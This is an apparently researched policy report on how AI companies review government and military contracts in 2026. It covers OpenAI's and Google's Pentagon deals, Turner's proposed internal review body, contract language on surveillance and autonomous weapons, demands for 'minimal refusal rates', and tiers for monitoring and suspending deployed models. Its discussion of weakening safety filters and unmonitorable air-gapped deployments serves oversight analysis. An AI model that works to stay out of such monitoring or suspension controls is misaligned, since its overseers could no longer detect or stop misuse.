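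The group reviews what OpenAI calls "model capability reports", a phrase quoted in a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. The tests behind these reports examine, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the results don't depend on who buys the model. If OpenAI cleared a model in August, then sold it in September to a tax office for answering letters and to a military command for choosing targets, neither sale would give the group a reason to meet again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrate on what a model can do.

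This division of labour is sensible, since repeating weapons tests for every customer would waste time and the testers may know little about military targeting. But someone negotiating a contract could truthfully report that the model has passed its safety review, and colleagues could wrongly assume that the review covered the deal.

Companies can also narrow what the committees review. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion and manipulation as a risk to test for before release, and left them largely to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, according to Fortune (2025). The change makes the company depend more on its contracts to prevent such misuse. If a government contract replaces the usual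 terms with an "all lawful purposes" clause, perhaps nobody has considered the risk.

Deadlines also interfere with capability reviews. Three people told reporters that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure in spring 2024 to rush testing of GPT-4 Omni so it could launch in May. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model, according to the Sun Journal.

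### OpenAI's new process for security work

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work. They also apply to its existing Pentagon contract. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgement.

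The principles cover the customer and the use, which the Safety Advisory Group's remit does not. OpenAI promises "a set process" for applying them to proposed deals, and its documented decisions are to build up into a kind of "case law". Targeting systems are to get extra scrutiny, and reviewers should consider how close the system comes to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

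OpenAI's Pentagon contract rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles rule out systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but don't require a person to approve each action. OpenAI considers the two consistent. The reviewers will therefore have to decide what "appropriate" means in each case. OpenAI hasn't named the people who decide or disclosed whether they can stop a deal. It calls the results of the process "recommendations", which suggests that they are advisory.

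Despite its title, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Zier only as OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives and a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. It mentions no power to review or refuse a contract. Her more than 15 years in defence policy would help her judge what officials need from a model, but may also make their requests easier for her to accept than they would be for an outsider.

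OpenAI has also hired Sarah Yager as its first lead for human rights and responsible deployment, with a focus on military uses. It approached her shortly after signing the February contract, and she started in June. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yager was wary of becoming a "branding exercise". She has since brought in international experts to try out prompts about high-stakes military situations, and engineers adjusted the models in response. This gives her influence over how the models behave, but the only power she describes over which deals OpenAI accepts is persuasion.

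Both women may have more authority than OpenAI has made public. The next major amendment to the Pentagon contract would be a good test of whether the new process applies before the company signs.

### When is it legitimate to skip a review?

Companies have good reasons to leave some deals out of review. Reviewers can't read every contract, lawyers sometimes grant exemptions, and some emergencies are real. The people who bypassed reviews in these cases could often have given one of these reasons, which makes a bypass hard to recognise at the time.

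The simplest way to bypass a review body is not to submit the project to it. Reviewers who see only what colleagues choose to submit have no way of noticing what is missing. Microsoft bypassed review this way in India, as did Axon with the school drones. In both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead also decided whether the reviewers would hear about the project.

A false claim that something was approved is easier to catch, because approvals leave records. To check, Toner asked for the documents and Murati asked the lawyer. If OpenAI had required every exemption to be in writing and to name the lawyer who granted it, neither would have had to rely on Altman's word.

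Emergencies are harder cases. In the weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government support beyond its normal contracts to help rescue hostages. Microsoft says it approved some requests, refused others, and limited both the services and how long it provided them. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft hasn't published the requests. But by Microsoft's account, people needed help that week and somebody could still refuse a particular request, neither of which was true at Axon. Smith's announcement concerned a product that Axon had barely begun to develop, so he could have spent a week consulting the board without delaying urgent help to anyone.

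Defining a deal as out of scope is probably the most dangerous way to bypass review, because nobody has to lie or break a rule. Google's April deal may have gone unreviewed this way, as an amendment to an existing contract. A standing body for government contracts, such as the one Turner proposed to Google, would need rules that cover amendments too.

Making the reviewers' findings binding would not have helped much in these cases. Nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board for a finding on the Indian test, and Axon's board never voted on drones in schools. A veto would have let Axon's board enforce the advice that the company openly rejected. But reviewers can't veto a deal they never see, so someone other than the deal's sponsor has to decide which deals go to them.

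## How would a standing review body for government contracts work?

The most detailed published design is Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), a generic version of the proposal he sent to Hassabis. It would create a seven-member Defense AI Review Body inside the company. An AI researcher on the body, rather than the deal's sponsor, would decide whether the body sees a deal before signature.

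The body would check contracts against two red lines, which Turner calls Standards. Under the first, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. Approving recommendations faster than anyone could assess them doesn't count as independent judgement. Under the second, the AI may not turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who haven't already been identified, based on specific facts, as subjects of investigation. Missile defence, logistics and translation are still allowed. The rules cover police and immigration agencies as well as the military. Turner also adds limits on air-gapped deployment and a procedure for classified contracts.

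### Seven members and one executive

At least four members come from AI research or development teams. Two come from teams that work on defence or public-sector deals, and one comes from outside AI research, such as a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. Turner gave Google's cloud business two seats to make the proposal less painful for it, which leaves five members with no career stake in defence revenue. The two public-sector members can vote on other teams' contracts, but must step aside from any contract that their own team or reporting chain originated, negotiated or manages.

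Members serve staggered two-year terms and spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, which promotion committees must count as part of each member's main job. At least four full-time staff prepare the files, and none of them may also work in defence sales or government relations. These provisions may matter as much as the voting rules, since reviewers who are short of time tend to approve contracts too easily.

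The company's chief scientist appoints the members, names the chair, and can remove any member by explaining the decision in writing to the whole body. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner calls the chief scientist the "single root of trust" and admits that he was relying entirely on Jeff Dean anyway. He argues that any design has to trust somebody at the start, and that this one needs the chief scientist to be reasonable only long enough to appoint the members.

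That seems too optimistic, because the same executive can empty the seats again. Turner did guard against one version of the problem. If the chief scientist leaves, the body's chair takes over the role's powers under the framework, so a chief executive can't make the reviewers compliant by replacing the chief scientist who backs them. Dean left Google in August 2026, so a body set up that spring would have needed this rule within months. But the rule also lets the chair, a member of staff, approve a contract against the body's finding, and the framework doesn't specify when a new chief scientist gets that power back. Nor does the rule help if the chief scientist stays but comes under pressure. Requiring the directors' consent to remove a member would help with that.

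### From draft to signature

Government contracts that might involve targeting, intelligence analysis of people, surveillance, predictive policing or biometric identification need a review before they are signed. Other contracts within the framework's scope can go ahead as soon as the parties sign, and the body reviews them within 15 business days. If the body then finds a red-line problem, the contract moves to full review.

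Turner designed the second track to avoid delaying most contracts, but it includes cyber work, which can be as serious as anything on the first track. A contract to break into foreign networks could go ahead without prior review unless somebody could foresee physical harm.

Before reviewing an unsigned contract, the body confirms that it has complete documentation. It then has ten business days to issue a written finding that the contract is compliant, needs modification, or is non-compliant. A written hold can extend the deadline by up to ten more business days. The finding must list what the members read and which criteria they applied. If the time runs out with no hold and no finding of non-compliance, the contract may proceed.

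A finding of non-compliance goes to the chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist then has two more business days to override it or pass it to the chief executive. Only these two can override the finding, and whoever does must explain why to the body in writing. The body can reply in writing to maintain its objection. If at least six of its seven members still object, or five in a targeting case, they send the file to a committee of the board of directors. The committee may ignore the file.

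The main penalty for an override is publicity inside the company. Once a year, everyone in the units that build or support the AI receives a report on how many findings executives overrode, at what level, and whether the body still disagreed. The report omits the findings themselves and the executives' reasons.

Between reports, an employee assigned to a deployment can ask for its status and must get an answer within ten business days. If executives overrode a finding, the company can't make that employee keep working on the deployment. This may deter a chief executive from overriding findings more than the yearly count does, because the project could lose engineers it needs.

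Before the company can change or dissolve the body, it has to give the same employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Budget cuts and seats left vacant for 30 days count as changes. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from weakening the body as quietly as, in his view, Google weakened its 2018 principles. The notice rule protects against gradual weakening, but it does little to stop a company that badly wants a particular contract, because the company can override the body's finding within days without changing the body itself.

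### The review clock against the deadlines of 2026

Suppose such a body had existed and had received a complete file on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, or on 1 April, while Google was negotiating.

| | File complete on 24 February | File complete on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Finding due | 10 March | 15 April |
| Chief scientist must override or escalate by | 16 March | 21 April |
| Finding due if the body issues a hold | 24 March | 29 April |
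| Actual event | Ultimatum expired on 27 February | Google signed on 27 April |

The ultimatum would have expired seven business days before the review body had to report. Members could finish early, but the framework has no shortened procedure and no rule for cases where a customer's deadline comes first. This would not have been a problem for Anthropic, because a company can refuse without a finding from the body. But a company that wanted to accept would have had to miss the deadline or break its own rules.

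OpenAI did accept, but it had been discussing expanded terms since at least 6 February. If it had submitted a complete file that day, the reviewers would have issued a finding by 23 February, allowing for Presidents' Day. That is four days before OpenAI signed, although the reviewers would have had to re-examine whatever changed in between.

In Google's case, the ordinary timetable would have worked, with six days to spare after the chief scientist's decision. If there had been a hold, the finding would have been due two days after the signing. Google could surely have waited two days, since the Pentagon's general deadline was still ten weeks away.

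The date the review period starts matters more than its length. Turner says his design caps delays at ten days, but even apart from the hold, the body decides when documentation is complete, with no deadline for doing so. A hostile reviewer could keep asking for documents, or a sales team could send a sparse file the day before signing and blame the reviewers for the delay. The framework gives the body access to every contract in its mandate but doesn't specify who must send it a draft, or when.

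### Gaps in the rules

If a contract can proceed when the reviewers don't respond, a shortage of time makes approval more likely, as it did among US patent examiners. Turner presumably accepted this to reassure executives worried about delay. But the yearly report would not show how often this happened, because it counts only reviews, findings and overrides, not contracts that went ahead because nobody finished reviewing them.

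The default also reverses if the body falls below four members, and all new contracts on the pre-signature track must then wait. A three-member body would therefore hold up every such contract even if it had time to review them, whereas an overworked body of seven might let them all go ahead unreviewed. A company could fix this and keep the time limit by requiring the chief scientist to sign a statement whenever a contract is going ahead unreviewed, and counting each statement as an override.

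The framework doesn't mention contract amendments, although both Google's April deal and OpenAI's move onto classified networks were amendments. Sharing the AI with an agency not named in the contract triggers a new review. After any other change, a customer could be using the new terms for months before anyone checked them, because the body reviews the active contracts in its mandate once a year unless any two members open a review sooner. The definition of a contract should include any amendment that adds a customer, a use or a network.

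If both public-sector members have stepped aside, the remaining five members can't provide the six votes needed to send a surveillance case to the directors. In a targeting case, all five would have to agree. Requiring a share of the participating members' votes, rather than a fixed number, would fix this flaw in the voting rule.

Turner's two passages on explaining an override need reconciling. One bars a new contract from proceeding until the chief scientist or chief executive has either started to fix the problem or explained in writing why not. The other gives them 30 days to explain. He may have meant the longer period only for contracts already in force, which would make sense, but the text applies it to overrides in general. The difference is large under a deadline, because the 30-day rule lets an executive sign the contract first and look for reasons afterward. Having to write the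 reasons before signing might help the executive notice that they are weak.

In Turner's proposal, a lawyer from the general counsel's office attends every deliberation without a vote. Turner asserts that this makes the body's records privileged, so that somebody suing the company couldn't obtain them. US courts generally ask whether people were communicating to get legal advice, and a lawyer's presence doesn't settle that. The body is also meant to reassure employees and protect the company's reputation, and an opposing lawyer would cite those purposes to argue against privilege. Turner also expects the company to be able to waive privilege selectively to show a court how careful it was, but a party that discloses the helpful part of a privileged record may have to disclose the rest on the same subject.

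A written record of the review could matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Turner cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison, rejecting the defence that the government had directed the work. He notes that no court has held an AI supplier liable on a comparable theory. He thinks the record would help a company defend itself against a claim of negligence. It probably would if executives followed the findings. If they had overridden one, the record would show that they knew about the problem, and fear of this could lead executives to press reviewers for milder wording.

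### Should the body be able to block a contract?

Turner made the body advisory so that executives would have less reason to reject it. Its members, budget and mandate have protections because overriding reviewers who lack credibility embarrasses nobody.

He allowed one exception. The company would need the body's approval before removing or altering the monitoring, classifiers and suspension controls that let it detect and stop a violation. This exception might have conflicted with Google's actual contract. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner complained that Google had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. The framework allows changes to filters and refusals through ordinary review, so the two would have conflicted only if the government had requested changes to the monitoring itself.

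Hassabis doubts that any such body would help. He told his biographer that a safety oversight board would probably make the wrong choice under real pressure, and that he had come to rely on earning trust and taking part in the decisions himself. Turner grants that a board might fail, but replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure with no transparency and worse incentives, such as shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. That is a good answer to the case for relying on trusted executives, but it doesn't show that seven employees would resist the pressure.

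Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that review without a veto can make matters worse. When many people share responsibility, each can blame the others. Institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't. Institutions can also document "due consideration" instead of changing a decision, which the paper calls laundering. The paper proposes a veto over the transfer and deployment of research, with triggers defined in advance, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. People from the communities most exposed to surveillance and military force would hold part of that veto, whereas Turner's body has no seat for them.

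Sahoo and colleagues support the argument with a small mathematical model. If *n* people or organisations share responsibility, and each further link in the chain coordinates with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can effectively enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, that is about 0.13. With a veto, they set the share to 1, which assumes that the veto works perfectly. The model therefore illustrates how responsibility gets diluted, but it can't be evidence that vetoes work. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body and that somebody needs to study real veto decisions.

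Their triggers would also need to be narrower for any company that sells to the military. "Credible military integration" describes every Pentagon contract, so vetoing contracts on that ground would mean leaving the market. Turner's two Standards are specific enough to serve as triggers, and a company could make the review body's findings on them binding and everything else advisory.

Meta set a precedent by making its Oversight Board's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram binding (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). But a wrong decision about a post does Meta little harm, while wrongly vetoing a government contract could lose a company a major customer and deprive the military of a useful tool. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, but for a government-run AI project.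 Congress would grant that board its power by law, whereas executives who create a veto without a law can usually abolish it.

Making the body's findings binding might help in negotiations, since a chief executive could truthfully tell an official that the decision was not theirs to make. It would also give people more reason to fight over who sits on the body, and sales staff more reason to describe a contract as out of scope. If executives will agree to either a veto or a guarantee that the body sees every contract, but not both, the guarantee should probably come first, because the known failures mostly involved reviewers who never saw the project.

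Readers who commented on Turner's essay argued more about people than about rules. One suggested that a company could agree to the government's terms and then comply badly on purpose. Turner answered that Google's contract left little room for this and that he couldn't think of anyone in its leadership who would try. Others wondered why Anthropic had refused. One credited its legal structure, which gives independent trustees the final say, and another replied that people can always find loopholes in such structures if they want to. People could find loopholes in Turner's framework too. It can slow executives down and make an override visible, but a refusal still depends on somebody wanting to refuse.

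### A committee of the board

Directors can replace a chief executive, which no review body can do. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could advise directors on subjects including military partnerships, and recommend that it report directly to them, ideally to a dedicated risk committee. Many directors work part-time and depend on what managers tell them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. Such an ally could have helped OpenAI's directors when they were trying to find out which GPT-4 features the safety panel had approved.

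Turner includes a channel of this kind, but says he put it in as something to trade away in negotiations. It would also be slow. In the April example, if the chief scientist took the full 30 days to explain an override made on 21 April, the directors might not receive the file until early June. Even if the explanation came the same day, the body would have until 5 May to send the file, eight days after Google signed. To act as a check on a contract, the directors need to hear about an override before the contract is signed. A two-line notice to the head of the risk committee would be enough, and would take the company less time than anything else in the framework.

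Schuett and colleagues warn that access to the directors achieves little if they care mainly about profit or lack the expertise to act on what they hear. They also describe internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's controls work and can report to the directors independently of management. An ethics board can do some of this work too, though Schuett and colleagues think most members would lack the skills and a part-time board wouldn't have enough time.

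For government contracts, it would be better to separate reviewing the contracts from checking the reviewers' work. Turner's body reviews contracts, audits a sample of those it didn't review, and approves the annual report on its own work. An internal auditor could instead compare the finance department's list of signed government contracts and amendments with the body's list. This takes no expertise in AI and would catch deals that bypassed the reviewers, provided the company bills for them.

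Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they assume an ethics board is doing it for them. For example, a lawyer may only skim a contract if they know that seven people will read it next week.

### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for promotions, but choosing them can go wrong. In 2019, Google shut down an external AI council a week after announcing it because of opposition to some of its members. Outsiders also need time to learn the product and, for classified work, a security clearance.

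Turner gives outsiders a small role. His review body can hire consultants to answer specific questions, but they have no independent access to the contract documents. A neutral party acceptable to both the company and its customer would check compliance.

An outside auditor is better suited to checking a company's review procedure than to reading a draft contract over a weekend. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026, and it has defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An outside auditor could check once a year whether a company had followed its own rules on contracts.

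Companies may be the wrong institutions to provide this check, however the review body is arranged. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police what governments do with AI, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. That limits what a company can learn after signing a contract, whoever sits on its review body. Forethought prefers strengthening oversight by other branches of government, but acknowledges that legislatures often lack the access and capacity for it. Until legislatures have both, a company's own review may be one of the few checks on a contract before it takes effect.

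### A public register of who can say no

Publishing who holds which power would cost much less than any of these bodies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to state publicly who inside it can stop a decision, who answers for a yes, and who outside checks the decision. (They also ask what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it, which matters less for a contract.)

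They require an answer to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the company should admit that. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge to be the most informative measure, since a count of stops misses every problem that people fixed earlier.

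Companies would record each decision before acting on it. A public summary would name the person who decided, but only a supervisor would see the names of those who objected. Turner's yearly report would go to employees and identify only whether the chief scientist or the chief executive overrode a finding. Thousands of people would receive the report, so it would probably leak.

A register can't stop a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the name on a record is "decoration" if the record can change nothing. If a company names one official, an impatient government might also know whom to pressure. But a company can publish the names and powers without getting its customer's agreement or revealing anything about a classified system. OpenAI could name in its register the person who decided in February that its safeguards were ready for classified work.

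## What must a company know before it signs?

Anyone who can refuse a contract needs to know what it allows. Critics of the 2026 Pentagon deals have argued over single words, such as "intentionally" and "should", in the few paragraphs that OpenAI published and reporters obtained. Before signing, a company could ask eight questions about every deal, and ask them again about every amendment that changes one of the answers.

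| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What people may offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the end users? | A list of the units that will have accounts | The name of the department |
| What will they use it for? | Written uses, with a dozen sample tasks for each | "Warfighting" |
| Whose reading of the law governs? | A clause naming who decides, and a legal opinion on each sensitive use | A list of statutes |
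| Which model and refusal settings will they get? | A version number, and refusal rates on agreed test prompts | A promise that safeguards will stay in place |
| What can the company observe? | A trial on the customer's network, showing which logs its staff can read | A diagram |
| Can it suspend service? | A clause, and a successful test of the switch | A right to raise concerns |
| Who may receive the system next? | Transfer terms, including those in partners' contracts | The main contract alone |
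| How does the company get out? | An end date, a termination clause and a handover plan | A general right to end the contract for breach |

Reviewers should mark each answer as supported by evidence, based on a promise, or unknown, so that the person signing can see how much of the deal depends on trust.

The Pentagon has fair reasons for leaving some answers open. Officers can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a list of planned operations would be valuable to a spy. Officials can instead invent sample tasks, which avoids much of this problem and gives the company's testers something to run.

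### Who decides what is lawful?

Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the customer is in practice the first to decide whether a use is lawful. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, written by a former CIA lawyer, points out that a customer doesn't breach such a clause by doing something only arguably illegal. Courts have ruled on so few national security questions that little is clearly illegal. For example, the military could use AI to build a profile of every undocumented immigrant from commercial databases and drone footage. The lawyer thinks doing this to citizens would violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, but doubts that the answer for undocumented immigrants is certain enough to prove a breach.

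Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the government acts on its own interpretation of a contract. A contractor who disagrees gets a ruling months or years later.

The government may also keep its interpretation secret. The executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking it can buy Americans' data without a warrant, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required one. No independent court has reviewed the practice, according to *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026).

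Turner's framework would give the company's general counsel and some reviewers access to the legal memoranda behind each intended use. The government may well refuse, since it sometimes withholds such memoranda even from Congress. The company could then ask the Pentagon's lawyers for a signed statement naming the use and the legal authority for it. The statement wouldn't make a doubtful use lawful, but an official's reluctance to sign would be some evidence that the legal basis is weak.

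Listing laws in a contract has some value. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the government promises in the contract to comply with the Fourth Amendment, OpenAI can argue that the government broke its promise to OpenAI.

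### Three phrases in OpenAI's contract

The amendment of 2 March bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" means that, to establish a breach, OpenAI must show what officials meant to do as well as that surveillance took place.

US agencies have long used the word "incidental" for data about Americans that they collect while pursuing other targets. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were American, the command obtained data on the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

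A second sentence in the amendment records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit prohibits "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of commercial data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to "deliberate" for the same reason it objects to "intentionally". Laperruque adds that the government has long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, and that searching data it already holds doesn't count. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its amendment mentions the use of commercial data as well as its purchase, which would have little point if only collection counted.

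The former CIA lawyer also says that the phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens and permanent residents, but not undocumented immigrants or temporary visitors.

OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. If so, the Pentagon would lose little by accepting a clause that doesn't depend on intent. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include incidental results that officials could foresee. Turner's red line on profiling from bulk data applies regardless of intent.

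The contract is narrower than OpenAI's public red line on autonomous weapons. It bars the system from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not bar the system from directing it independently.

The former CIA lawyer knows of no statute that would fill the gap, and concludes that the paragraph "effectively achieves nothing". The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is a weaker requirement than having a person approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

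Even a rule that requires human approval may not achieve much. Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated. One operator said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

OpenAI's answer is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, and its contract covers only the cloud. This is decent protection against a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but weaker protection against a weapon that stays connected and receives targets from a model in a data centre. The contract could cover that case by forbidding anyone to send the model's output to a weapon unless an identified person has approved that particular attack.

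OpenAI says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes can't loosen the limits on its system. If it does, the Pentagon would still be contractually bound to follow today's surveillance law when using the system, even if Congress later weakened that law. A plain "all lawful purposes" clause would not give OpenAI this protection.

The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 with a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a particular version. The statutes carry only the years that identify them, such as 1947 and 1978, and the opening permission has no date. Tillipman says the answer depends on wording that OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI's national security lead has said the company meant "lawful" to refer to the law at the time of signing, but the blog essay *All Lawful Use* replies that contract law doesn't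 usually work that way.

Tying a contract to the law as of a certain date also preserves any gaps in that law, and the government can still reinterpret it. A company that wants protection from later changes in the law should attach the dated rules to the contract and state that such changes may narrow the permitted uses but not widen them.

### Google's "should not"

Google hasn't published its contract. The reported text comes from The Information, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main sentence. In it, both parties agree on two things that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for": mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".

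Lawyers normally write "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something. "Should not" reads more like advice, and "not intended for" describes what the parties had in mind when they signed. The final condition causes more trouble because it could apply only to weapons or to both items, an ambiguity that moving a few words would have removed. If it applies to both, the contract allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as suitable people oversee it.

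Google also has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Together, the two provisions state what should happen but give Google no obvious way to act on it. If Google objected to a surveillance programme, the Pentagon could reply that the programme was lawful and therefore not Google's decision. The first provision might still help Google in a dispute over an ambiguous term elsewhere in the contract, and it gives Google's staff something to cite when they complain.

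Google's spokesperson defended the deal as providing access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on standard industry terms. Running the models on its own machines could be a safeguard, since Google might then see some of the use, but "including" allows for other arrangements. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

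OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack may be more limited than it sounds. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI can cite its control of the safety stack. Tillipman notes that outsiders can't tell which provision prevails. In his January directive, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". A contract sentence saying which provision takes precedence would be safer than relying on the quality of the model.

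### Which text did the company sign?

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows how hard this question can be to answer. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for final, executed contracts only, not drafts. The papers it received included a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which was not marked as a draft. This version required OpenAI to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The document that both sides signed on 6 February indicated agreement to a version with the same label.

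The government lawyer who had confirmed the text as final withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised an explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

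OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, the Pentagon agrees that the text was a draft, and a mix-up between versions is quite plausible. But nobody has released the text that would prove it. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out.

The Pentagon's own staff apparently needed days to work out which text was final. A review body therefore can't assume that the chief executive will sign the draft it read. Before the company signs, a lawyer should compare the final file with the version the reviewers cleared and send them every difference, including changes to definitions and lists of deliverables. In this case, the contested words were in a definition, where someone checking only the section on permitted uses could have missed them. The reviewers should also receive the signed copy.

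The phrase also needs to be defined in numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model should stop refusing ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military planner might reasonably want the model to help with that, and a medic asking about nerve gas would certainly want an answer.

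Reviewers could ask for a set of test prompts sorted by subject, with the model's refusal rate for each. They might accept a rate near zero for battlefield medicine and insist on a high one for profiling Americans. A single overall rate would hide this difference. The contract should also name the model version and specify whether a replacement needs new approval, since Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release.

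Civilian contracts may soon raise the same problem. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

### Who will use it, and who gets it next?

OpenAI's agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Laperruque considers this a meaningful limit, but he asks how it applies to a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run its searches. A company could settle the first question by listing the permitted units in the contract and specifying how the limit applies to staff on loan to them. To prevent the second problem, it needs a rule against running tasks for excluded agencies and a way to detect violations.

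Resale makes this harder. The military used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, so some of the relevant terms may be in a contract between Anthropic and Palantir. Tillipman warns that a developer's direct agreement with the government may not determine how officials use the model in the field. Reviewers therefore also need the partner's contract.

Turner's framework would require the customer to notify the company before sharing the system with another agency, and partners to impose the same limits on anyone they give it to. These clauses make the rules clear, but they work only if an official or a partner reports the transfer. A company may not know how its system is being used. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, The Intercept reported.

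### What can the company see and stop?

Turner sorts deployments into three tiers and allows the riskiest uses only where the company can watch them. In his first tier, the company hosts the model and keeps its full safety stack.

Even a company that hosts the model itself can't see a user's purpose. A request to summarise somebody's phone records looks much the same whether or not a judge has approved the search. On a busy platform, staff can read only a small sample of requests, and on a classified network only cleared staff can read any. Before signing, the company needs to know how many cleared staff it has, what triggers an alert, and whether those staff can discuss an alert with anyone who has authority to act.

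OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that may cover some of this, but the Pentagon redacted all of it. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section. Oversight terms could still be in those companies' classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting to receive.

The second tier is a private cloud on the customer's premises, connected to the company. Turner allows targeting and surveillance-related work here too, as long as the contract guarantees the connection and gives access to company staff with security clearances. The company should test the connection from its own end and ask which logs it transmits. If the link carried software updates in but no records out, the company could improve the model but couldn't see how it was used. If the customer obstructs monitoring, Turner proposes that the company suspend service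 within 15 days unless it regains access.

The third tier is air-gapped systems, where the company can't observe anything, so Turner limits them to work such as translation, logistics and predicting when equipment will need repair. He would also supply narrow models, using techniques meant to remove other abilities, and make each licence expire after 12 months. He accepts that a customer holding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, might restore those abilities. His test is whether restoring them would cost more than it was worth.

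That test is hard to apply because a company has to estimate how much effort a well-funded military would make. Even a model that can only translate is useful for surveillance if someone feeds it intercepted messages. Unless the company builds in a timer, a military could break its agreement and keep using the model on a disconnected network after the licence expires. Turner's rule would still have ruled out deploying a general-purpose model in Anthropic's position, where the company cannot see how officials use it for intelligence and targeting.

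A company that accepts a deployment it can't monitor directly has to do its checking before delivery. It can test the exact model on sample tasks and ask the customer to report back afterwards. With Claude Gov, for example, an official with a security clearance could send Anthropic a monthly count of the prompts that the built-in tool scored as high-risk, without revealing any of them. Anthropic would still have to trust the official, but it would notice if a report were missing.

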